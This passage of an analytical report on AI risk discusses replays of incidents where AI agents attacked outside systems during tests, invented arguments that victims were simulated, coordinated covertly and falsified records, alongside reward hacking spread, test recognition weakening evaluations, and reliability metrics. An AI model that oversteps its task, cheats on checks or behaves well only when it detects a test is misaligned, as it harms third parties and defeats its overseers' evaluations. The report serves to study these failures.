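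After about four additions of new facts, the model was more likely than not to answer that the attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it still attacked in every replay after 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The ban was far more effective than the facts, though a 12% failure rate is poor for an explicit prohibition.

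If the original attack had been an honest misunderstanding, correcting the misunderstanding should have prevented it. Anthropic's results for its own incident were a little more encouraging. Milder hints that the internet was real made no clear difference there either, but one unmistakable statement that it was real stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route, although in 22% of the replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish it. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its statement immediately before the decision, whereas AISI put its facts in a summary that the model's later work could crowd out.

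Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so this is no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. In the attacks by the various models, only 11% to 57% of the chains of thought mentioned harm to real people or systems.

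The researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main stated reason in the runs where it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack (%) | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
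| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The last column changes the meaning of some of the scores. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it thought it couldn't, so its clean record is weak evidence of restraint. A more capable model with the same attitude would attack more often. This may partly explain why the attack rate among OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% and then 32%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it saw were fabricated.

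Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training as a possible cause, while AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Results were worse in Anthropic's own simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

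### The dispute over "rogue"

Accounts differ on whether the break-ins showed a runaway machine or a badly run test. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, treats them mainly as failures of containment. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", because the testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days and argues that they "do not make a rogue AI".

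Others focus on the agents' goals. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at the company Secure, told IT Brief UK that "AI went rogue" misses the point, because AISI's agent had a hard problem to solve and deception "emerged as a by-product". The legal scholar Deven Desai similarly says that software was pursuing a goal for which nobody had set limits. This fits Anthropic's incidents quite well, since none of the four sets of instructions stated which systems were allowed. It fits OpenAI's agents less well, because they recognised that they were outside their task and went ahead. Even explicit limits did not always work. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a written ban, and often ignored a reminder it had received three turns earlier.

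Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people had lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's testers connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI connected theirs on purpose. Martin thought the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests. The lack of monitoring explains why the attacks went on for so long, but better monitoring would not have changed what the agents were trying to do.

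One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one. People who expect an AI takeover can point to hundreds of agents that organised themselves without permission, falsified records and persuaded others to make sacrifices for the group. A takeover would need all of these abilities, but it would also need a goal that outlasts the test, and investigators have found no sign of one in any of the incidents. Taylor's misguided power-seeker is perhaps a closer match to what happened, because agents carried out a serious attack very competently and had little to gain from it, though they were pursuing a score rather than power.

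"Rogue" describes these agents more accurately if it means that they knowingly broke rules than if it means that they rebelled, because they were trying to do well on the tests their developers had given them. "Accident" describes the misconfigurations and broken tasks, but the attacks that followed were mostly deliberate and, in the replays, often repeatable.

Replaying an incident can't always show whether a model was reckless or scheming, however. A reckless model should attack again in the replay, whereas a schemer that recognised the replay as a test should behave well. The newer Claude models' good behaviour could therefore result from better training or from detecting tests, and AISI has not been able to distinguish between these explanations.

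## Why catastrophe stories about erratic AI are rare

Real AI agents have deleted the wrong files and mistaken the internet for a simulation, yet few writers on AI catastrophe base their stories on such mistakes. This may be because of the way people tell stories, and it may also reflect a sound judgement that accidents rarely do enough damage to end a civilisation.

### How rare they are

It is hard to measure how rare these stories are, because people who study AI in fiction tend to sort plots by the fears they express rather than by what goes wrong with the machine. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and grouped the fears into four categories: that people will lose their humanity, become useless, lose interest in one another, or face an uprising. None of these is about a machine that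 simply breaks down. Accident plots were apparently not common enough to need their own category, but a broad category can include a fair number of them. *Westworld*, for example, would presumably count as an uprising, although most of its robots have no motive to rebel.

Researchers' scenarios also tend not to centre on erratic AI. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 people who work on AI risk to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. The five were a takeover by a superintelligent machine, the scenarios in the two halves of Christiano's essay, war, and misuse. Malfunctions play a large part only in the second of Christiano's scenarios, where influence-seeking systems exploit them.

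Lists of AI risks include unreliability much more often than catastrophe stories do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types. One type is "lack of capability or robustness", and another includes cascading failures among interacting agents.

Accident stories are also common in fields that have accidents to study. Writers on nuclear war have decades of false alarms, financial regulators have the 2010 flash crash, and safety engineers have Three Mile Island. Johnson's flash wars, the Bank of England's warnings about herding and Arnold and Toner's chlorine leak all come from fields like these. Such stories are rarer when the subject is AI itself and the stakes are civilisation as a whole. GO-Science had a scenario about unpredictable AI in its 2023 set but replaced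 it in 2026, and its most dangerous new scenario has an AI that hides its goals. In film, the shortage seems to have less to do with the stakes than with the need for a villain.

### Good stories and likely ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed good-story bias as an explanation in a 2002 paper on human extinction. This is the tendency to overestimate the probability of events that make good stories, because films and novels have made those events familiar. Bostrom asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no successor. He thought this scenario might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off robot warriors, though not much fun to watch.

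Bostrom argues that entertainers choose plots that hold an audience, and that the audience then mistakes familiar plots for likely ones. *Westworld* fits the first claim, since it becomes a chase as soon as the story needs suspense. But a disaster story can hold an audience without giving the machine a motive. The novel *Fail-Safe*, in which a blown condenser causes the disaster, sold very well, and the 2019 television series *Chernobyl* found a large audience for a reactor accident. In both, the conflict comes from people, who lie, argue and make terrible decisions. An accident story therefore needs good human characters, and a writer who wants the machine on screen throughout will find it easier to give the machine a purpose.

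The bias explains researchers' preferences less well. Many of them worry about a takeover in which the AI hides its aims until it can win all at once, and nobody resists. This would make almost as poor a film as Bostrom's sudden extinction. The bias gives readers a reason to distrust their sense that a familiar story is plausible, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

Another explanation is that people see intentions where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, that fought or chased one another.

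Viewers who attribute intentions to triangles will surely do the same with a computer that talks. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, wrongly reports that a part of the antenna is about to fail. When the astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL kills most of the crew. Audiences remember HAL as a murderer, even though the trouble begins with an error.

Specialists sometimes do something similar. An expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues considered a coding agent that had deleted part of a company's live database, much as Replit's agent did. The expert classed this as AI pursuing its own goals, because the deletion was presumably a step on a checklist the agent had written for itself. That reading is defensible, but it explains an accident in terms of the machine's aims.

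However, the experiment is a limited guide to AI, because Heider and Simmel animated the shapes to look as if they were chasing and hiding, whereas an erratic machine would not move in a way that suggested purpose. People are also sometimes right to see a purpose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did have a goal.

### *The Fear Index*

Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011) starts from a real accident, the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Its hero, Alexander Hoffmann, is a physicist who runs a hedge fund in Geneva. His program, VIXAL-4, scans the news and the internet for signs of fear and bets on how the markets will react. The novel follows Hoffmann up to and through the crash.

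Hoffmann receives a first edition of Charles Darwin's book about the expression of emotions, and an intruder attacks him at home. When he investigates, he finds that the orders and invitations seem to have come from himself, because VIXAL has been using his identity. VIXAL has also dropped the hedges meant to limit the fund's losses, and it profits enormously when prices collapse. Hoffmann sets fire to the building that houses its computers, but it goes on trading.

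US regulators had published a factual explanation of the crash a year before Harris's novel came out. It involved many unrelated programs, none of which was meant to cause a crash. Harris replaced them with one hidden mind, so Hoffmann has somebody to hunt and every odd event in the book has the same cause.

The remedy in the novel is also different. Hoffmann tries to destroy VIXAL, whereas the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped the real fall by halting trading for five seconds. A reader who knew the crash only from the novel would look for a culprit and might never ask how the programs affected one another.

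Harris's novel is unusually good evidence about the choice between writing about an accident and writing about a machine with a will, because he had a recent, well-documented accident to use and still wrote about the machine. But one novel cannot prove a general rule, and Harris writes thrillers, a genre that depends on pursuit.

### Scenarios that planners can use

People who write scenarios for a living have a different reason to avoid messy accidents. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn writes that he would much prefer a scenario in which one component clearly mattered most, because he could reason backwards from it to a few important problems and work on those. In his own scenario, many dangers grow at once, so he has no such starting point and no good answer when people ask exactly how AI would go wrong.

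His practical advice is correspondingly thin. He recommends a "triage mode", in which people give up on reaching a very low level of risk and drop projects that have no clear effect within a year. This gives researchers criteria for choosing their work but doesn't identify specific projects.

A strategic AI is also easier to reason about than an erratic one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the standard argument, known as instrumental convergence. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a clever enough machine should seek both, whether its goal is to make paperclips or prove a theorem. A scenario writer can therefore work out the machine's next step without knowing much about it, which isn't possible for a system whose mistakes vary from day to day.

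But this explains the shortage of stories about general chaos better than the shortage of stories about accidents. Accident scenarios are useful to planners when somebody can act on them. An exchange can pause trading, and an army can change its rules for launching a missile. This is probably why accident scenarios are common in finance and defence, where a single authority controls part of the system. A writer concerned with the whole world has no such authority to address.

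### Can an accident end a civilisation?

The shortage might instead be deliberate. Many writers on extinction pick a strategic AI because accidents tend to be local and people recover from them, whereas an adversary adapts and can block the recovery.

Joseph Carlsmith gives this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in 2022. He grants that AI could go badly wrong in other ways, but thinks power-seeking is the most obvious route from unintended AI behaviour to a catastrophe on this scale.

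He draws a comparison with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage can be terrible but "remains passive". Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and to stop from spreading, but it is not trying to spread, and it cannot outthink the people trying to contain it. A capable AI that wanted to keep its power would work against them.

An AI that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people take that power away. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. Most of the accidents in Arnold and Toner's stories support his view, because people could contain them, for example by grounding the taxis or closing the vents.

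The argument is weakest where people have too little time to notice and contain an error. If a government has connected a warning system to its nuclear missiles, the system already has enormous power, and switching it off after a launch would not undo the launch. The AI in such a story can be entirely passive in Carlsmith's sense, since the missiles do the killing. Even this need not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might still be able to rebuild.

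The comparison with contamination also omits self-replication, as Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote. Pathogens and computer viruses copy themselves without being intelligent, and he considers them a closer comparison to a power-seeking AI. An agent that copied itself across the internet because of a bug would fall between a meltdown and an adversary. It would have no plan, but every copy would make cleanup harder.

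People may also be unwilling to switch off a faulty system. One expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues imagines millions of AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody foresaw. People depend on them so heavily that "we will not be able to 'just turn it off'" and look for the fault. Users keep the agents running because hospitals and food deliveries would stop without them, not because the agents resist.

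### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a catastrophe can build up from smaller disruptions, without a single decisive event. Under her accumulative hypothesis, these disruptions gradually weaken a society until an event it might once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

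She objects partly to how catastrophe is defined, quoting the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes it to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Anyone who adopts this definition will write few stories about accumulated accidents, because such accidents would not count as an existential catastrophe however badly they ended.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and hackers can get into household appliances. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small AI errors that had hardly mattered before grow worse in the confusion and spread to healthcare and communications. Regional conflicts turn into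 larger wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other.

This scenario is weak as a story about erratic AI because somebody orchestrated the cyberattack, and most of the earlier damage comes from misuse and bad policy. Machine error makes the disaster worse but does not start it. The rest of the plot would still work if the trigger were instead a faulty update to the software that runs the grids.

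Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. Most of the economies recovered, and vaccines reached countries through the same connections as the disease.

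Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a fuller account of how one harm could make another worse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales counts accidents among the harms and says AI could increase the harm from accidents in two ways. It might make more mistakes than people but be so cheap that companies use it anyway. Or it might make fewer mistakes, but run such large and interconnected systems that each mistake does more damage.

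The harms combine mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals, and people grow tired of disasters. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong. Rich people may feel little urgency, because an AI failure that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.

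Whether small accidents can add up to a collapse depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose that each accident destroys 5 points of a society's capacity, out of 100, and that people repair half of all the outstanding damage before the next one. The damage left just after each accident then levels off at 10 points. In general,

damage after the next accident = (1 − repair rate) × present damage + new damage

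Suppose that damage also slows repair. The repair rate starts at 50% and drops by one percentage point for every point of outstanding damage. If each accident does 5 points of damage, the total levels off at about 14 points. If each does 7, the total keeps rising, and by the 29th accident it has passed 50 points and repair has stopped. Between the eighth accident and the 20th, though, the total rises by less than a point per accident, so the society would seem stable.

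These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is about the repair rate. Carlsmith expects people to correct such problems in time, which amounts to a high and fairly steady rate. Kasirzadeh and Bales expect the rate to fall as the harm mounts. None of them measures it, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations. The rate might also rise, because accidents often lead to better safeguards, as the 2010 crash led to wider trading halts. Bales mentions that dramatic accidents could bring careful regulation, which would reduce other harms too, but deliberately sets this possibility aside to study how things could go wrong.

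The polycrisis argument is weakest at its last step, from polycrisis to existential catastrophe. Bales describes three main routes. A few people or countries could gain extreme and lasting power, people could hand over control of society to competing AI systems, or an AI could seize power from a society too weakened to resist. Accidents may help bring about any of these outcomes, but the outcomes are not themselves accidents. Bales starts with faulty machines and disinformation, but still needs something purposeful, or at least a permanent change in who holds power, to explain why humanity never recovers. This supports a modest version of Carlsmith's claim. Accidents may well contribute to an existential catastrophe, but outside nuclear war it is hard to describe one that they cause by themselves.

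### What 272 experts expected

Experts worry about unreliable AI much more than the small number of stories about it would suggest. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 specialists in AI risk for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

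The experts estimated about a 17% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI pursuing its own goals if companies and governments carried on as before, and 9% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Lack of capability or robustness was not among the five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions, and no risk fell below 5%, so its chance was between 5% and 10%. With these precautions, the experts therefore thought a catastrophe from AI with its own goals was at most about twice as likely as one from AI that fails to work properly. Nearly the same number claimed expertise in each risk, 125 for goals and 127 for capability and robustness.

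Neither risk was among the five with the highest average severity, but false or misleading information was. That risk includes AI that spreads falsehoods inadvertently, which is a kind of unreliability. Its chance of catastrophe if nothing changed was 12.8%, lower than that of AI with its own goals, but its average severity can still be higher because a high probability of moderate harm raises the average.

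The study's risk categories do not closely match the distinction between erratic and scheming AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines lack of capability or robustness as a failure to perform reliably under varying conditions. That covers a system that is always mediocre as well as one that is usually excellent but occasionally fails. The category for AI pursuing its own goals includes systems that openly exploit a badly written objective as well as those that deceive people to gain power. The definition of dangerous capabilities, the category with the highest chance of catastrophe (21.5%), lists malicious people, misaligned AI and system failure together. So some of the experts' concern about accidents is probably spread across several other risks.

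The probabilities may be too high. The experts were not trained forecasters, many volunteered, and they rated only the subjects they worked on, which may especially worry them. Saeri and colleagues add that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Any overestimation should affect the comparison between the two risks less than it affects either figure, although experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

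The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe matters more. US shares are worth tens of trillions of dollars, so they can lose $100 billion on an ordinary day, and the AI market crash that Thomas describes would cost many times that. An expert could accept everything Carlsmith says about extinction and still expect unreliable AI to cause a catastrophe of this size. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Most AI takeover stories involve disasters at least that large. An accident that killed a million people would be one of the worst in history but would still fall below that scale.

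## How the warning signs differ

The experts in the Delphi study took both unreliable AI and AI with its own goals seriously, so it would help to know in advance which danger a system poses. In his 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein was optimistic about unreliable AI because he thought that if models are simply incoherent, this "will be obvious at every stage of development". He worried more about a coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal, because it might seem cooperative until the difference between its goal and ours began to matter.

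He also suggested a warning sign of that second danger. In his survey, the entities that people ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. This might change if very intelligent AIs began to examine their own behaviour and make it more consistent, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a mission. He argued that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, developers should worry about the more frightening kind of misalignment.

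Treating a joint rise in capability and consistency as a sign of scheming would raise many false alarms. Developers want consistent models, so a model that improves in both ways may just be a better product. The sign could also miss a real schemer, whose ordinary mistakes might be as scattered as any other model's and give it high error incoherence.

The optimistic half of his argument has a simpler weakness, which is that a fault is obvious only if it happens often enough for someone to see it.

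### What a clean test record allows

Drug researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. Their rule of thumb, explained in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, is that if none of *n* participants has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. The rule has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

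The same reasoning works for AI. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With a higher failure rate than this, the tests would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

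Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times without a failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, though it may be much lower. At 0.1%, the model would fail 1,000 times a day if customers ran it a million times a day. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three million test runs without a failure.

Testing alone can't show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues mention that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by the same rule would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Aircraft engineers rely instead on knowing how each part can fail and how the failures combine, but nobody can yet list these for a language model.

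The rule also assumes that the testers would notice any failure, that the runs are independent, and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

The last assumption is the one that a scheming AI would break. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise tell us anything. With *r* as the share it recognises, the limit becomes

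highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

In the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated. If a model recognised the same share of 3,000 tests and behaved perfectly whenever it did, only the other 330 would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Even if it passed all of those, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.9%, or 9,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. If it recognised every test, a clean record of any length would be worthless. Running more tests of the same kind therefore helps to detect an erratic AI but may not help to detect a scheming one.

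One agent's cheating can make others more likely to cheat, even when none of them is scheming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy one another's cheating, using 20,111 agents drawn from six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer who tested the agents one at a time could accurately measure a low rate of cheating and still badly underestimate the rate in a team.

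### Near misses and small accidents

If tests can't find rare failures, the next best source of warnings is near misses in real use, provided people report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

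The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This gives people a reason to report their own mistakes, so other crews can learn from them before a similar mistake causes an accident.

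Many safety managers treat small accidents as a forecast of large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company engineer, who estimated in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If the ratio were fixed, a factory that halved its small accidents would also halve its large ones.

Safety researchers have disputed this for decades. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio, and small accidents often have different causes from large ones. BP's refinery at Texas City exploded in 2005, killing 15 people, after operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its American refineries for evidence that the plants themselves were safe. Those rates include injuries from slips and falls, which have little to do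 with the risk of an explosion.

Small accidents probably help predict large ones only when both have the same cause. They can give some warning about erratic AI, because an agent that loses track of an instruction and deletes somebody's email could delete a hospital's records through the same lapse. A competent schemer would avoid minor misconduct that might expose it, so a fall in minor incidents would not show that the danger from scheming had fallen.

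Cheating on tests falls somewhere in between. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning sign for more important work. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 tasks to test whether models that had learned to cheat when the stakes were low would also cheat when they were high, and found that they did. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Minor cheating may therefore predict serious AI failures better than minor injuries predicted major accidents at BP.

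Small AI accidents are plentiful. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. For every severe incident, there were about five significant ones and 23 negligible or minor ones, far fewer than in Heinrich's pyramid. The difference probably means very little, since few people post about an agent that did no harm, and nobody has verified the reports.

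Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of the reports and destructive actions for 17.2%, while backdoors, or secret ways into a program, account for only 0.4%. Users can report only what they notice, and they are unlikely to notice a well-hidden backdoor, so these figures may overstate how often agents are careless rather than scheming.

An incident without a victim may never become public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #79* how OpenAI's agents were cooperating covertly before they attacked Hugging Face. A secret message board without an attack would have been an ideal near miss to report to other developers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt the incident reporting and post-mortem analysis that dangerous industries already use.

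### Getting used to faults

Reports of faults are useful only if the faults still alarm people. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a history of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people stop being alarmed, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas damaging them. Engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981, studied it, and concluded that enough of the ring remained to make the next flight safe. The damage recurred on later flights, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and damage that violated the design gradually came to be expected and accepted up to a limit. On the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings, but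 they could not prove it to their managers' satisfaction. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan's main point is that the people involved mostly followed the rules. Each decision was a small step from the one before and seemed reasonable by comparison. Perrow puts more weight on avoidable mistakes by managers. The shuttle's 24 successful flights were also much weaker evidence of safety than they looked, because a run of 24 successes is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

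The developers in Hobbhahn's scenario have gone through the same process, and dismiss their agents' deceptions because the agents are so good at coding. Real testers may be partway through it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. All five models in its hacking tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When every model cheats, a buyer can only choose the one that cheats least, and it becomes harder to treat any particular case as a reason to stop.

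Tolerating an AI's minor violations is a mistake in both scenarios, though probably a worse one if the AI is scheming. People who tolerate an erratic system at least have some idea how often it fails, but a schemer could hide a serious act among the minor violations that people have learned to ignore.

Something similar may happen among AI agents. Agents in Vaid's experiments rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The agents picked up cheating by imitation within minutes, whereas the drift that Vaughan described takes years.

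### What testers measure now

Tests in 2026 measure reliability in more detail than a single success rate. Some detect scatter (variance) and others a consistent tendency (bias). This distinction only partly matches the one between erratic and scheming AI, because a consistent tendency can come from a blind spot or a bad habit as well as a hidden goal.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still performs well when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. Besides the customer-service job, they used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They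 reworded each instruction five times, gave tools a 20% chance of failing and changed the format of the data.

Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service job and barely any on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, yet many did worse when researchers reworded an instruction. Models also varied between runs, even with the temperature set to zero on those that allowed it. Rabanser and colleagues attribute such variation to causes like server load and rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

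A model's low confidence could warn of failure, but the results are mixed. Newer models are better calibrated, so answers given with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that gave 80% confidence for every answer and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence has generally improved on customer service tasks, but not noticeably on the GAIA benchmark.

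The consistency and robustness scores mostly measure how much an agent's behavior varies. Rabanser and colleagues make clear that an agent with good scores can still be dangerous, since it can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user never intended. They also leave safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

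In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured scatter and tendency together. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate each model's chance of being right on a single try and its chance of being right on all 16 tries at a family, four per question. The last column below shows what the chance of 16 right answers would be if every try carried the same independent risk of error.

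| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right on all 16 tries (%) | All 16 right if errors were random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 56.8 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

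Small differences between models on a single try become large ones over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the second, with 4.4 of those points due to refusals to answer. All the models do much better than they would if their errors were random, which means the errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of a model's shortfall came from questions it got wrong every time and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

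Models differ widely in how consistent their errors are. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and, with four tries at each question, right at least once on 97.9%, so nearly all of its few errors were on questions it kept getting wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 68.7% to 83.6%, so extra tries removed almost half of its errors. The most capable model on this exam therefore also makes the most consistent errors, which is roughly the combination Sohl-Dickstein said to watch for. The explanation is probably harmless, because 73% of wrong answers across all the models came from misreading an image, and a mistake such as miscounting mugs doesn't involve pursuing a goal.

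The exam also shows how a consistent error can look erratic. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three drew 11 wrong answers in total. A user who asked one of those three and then the fourth would think the model had suddenly broken down. A second model from another company would probably have made the same mistake, making it a poor check on the first. These questions overstate how often models make mistakes in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some model had already got wrong.

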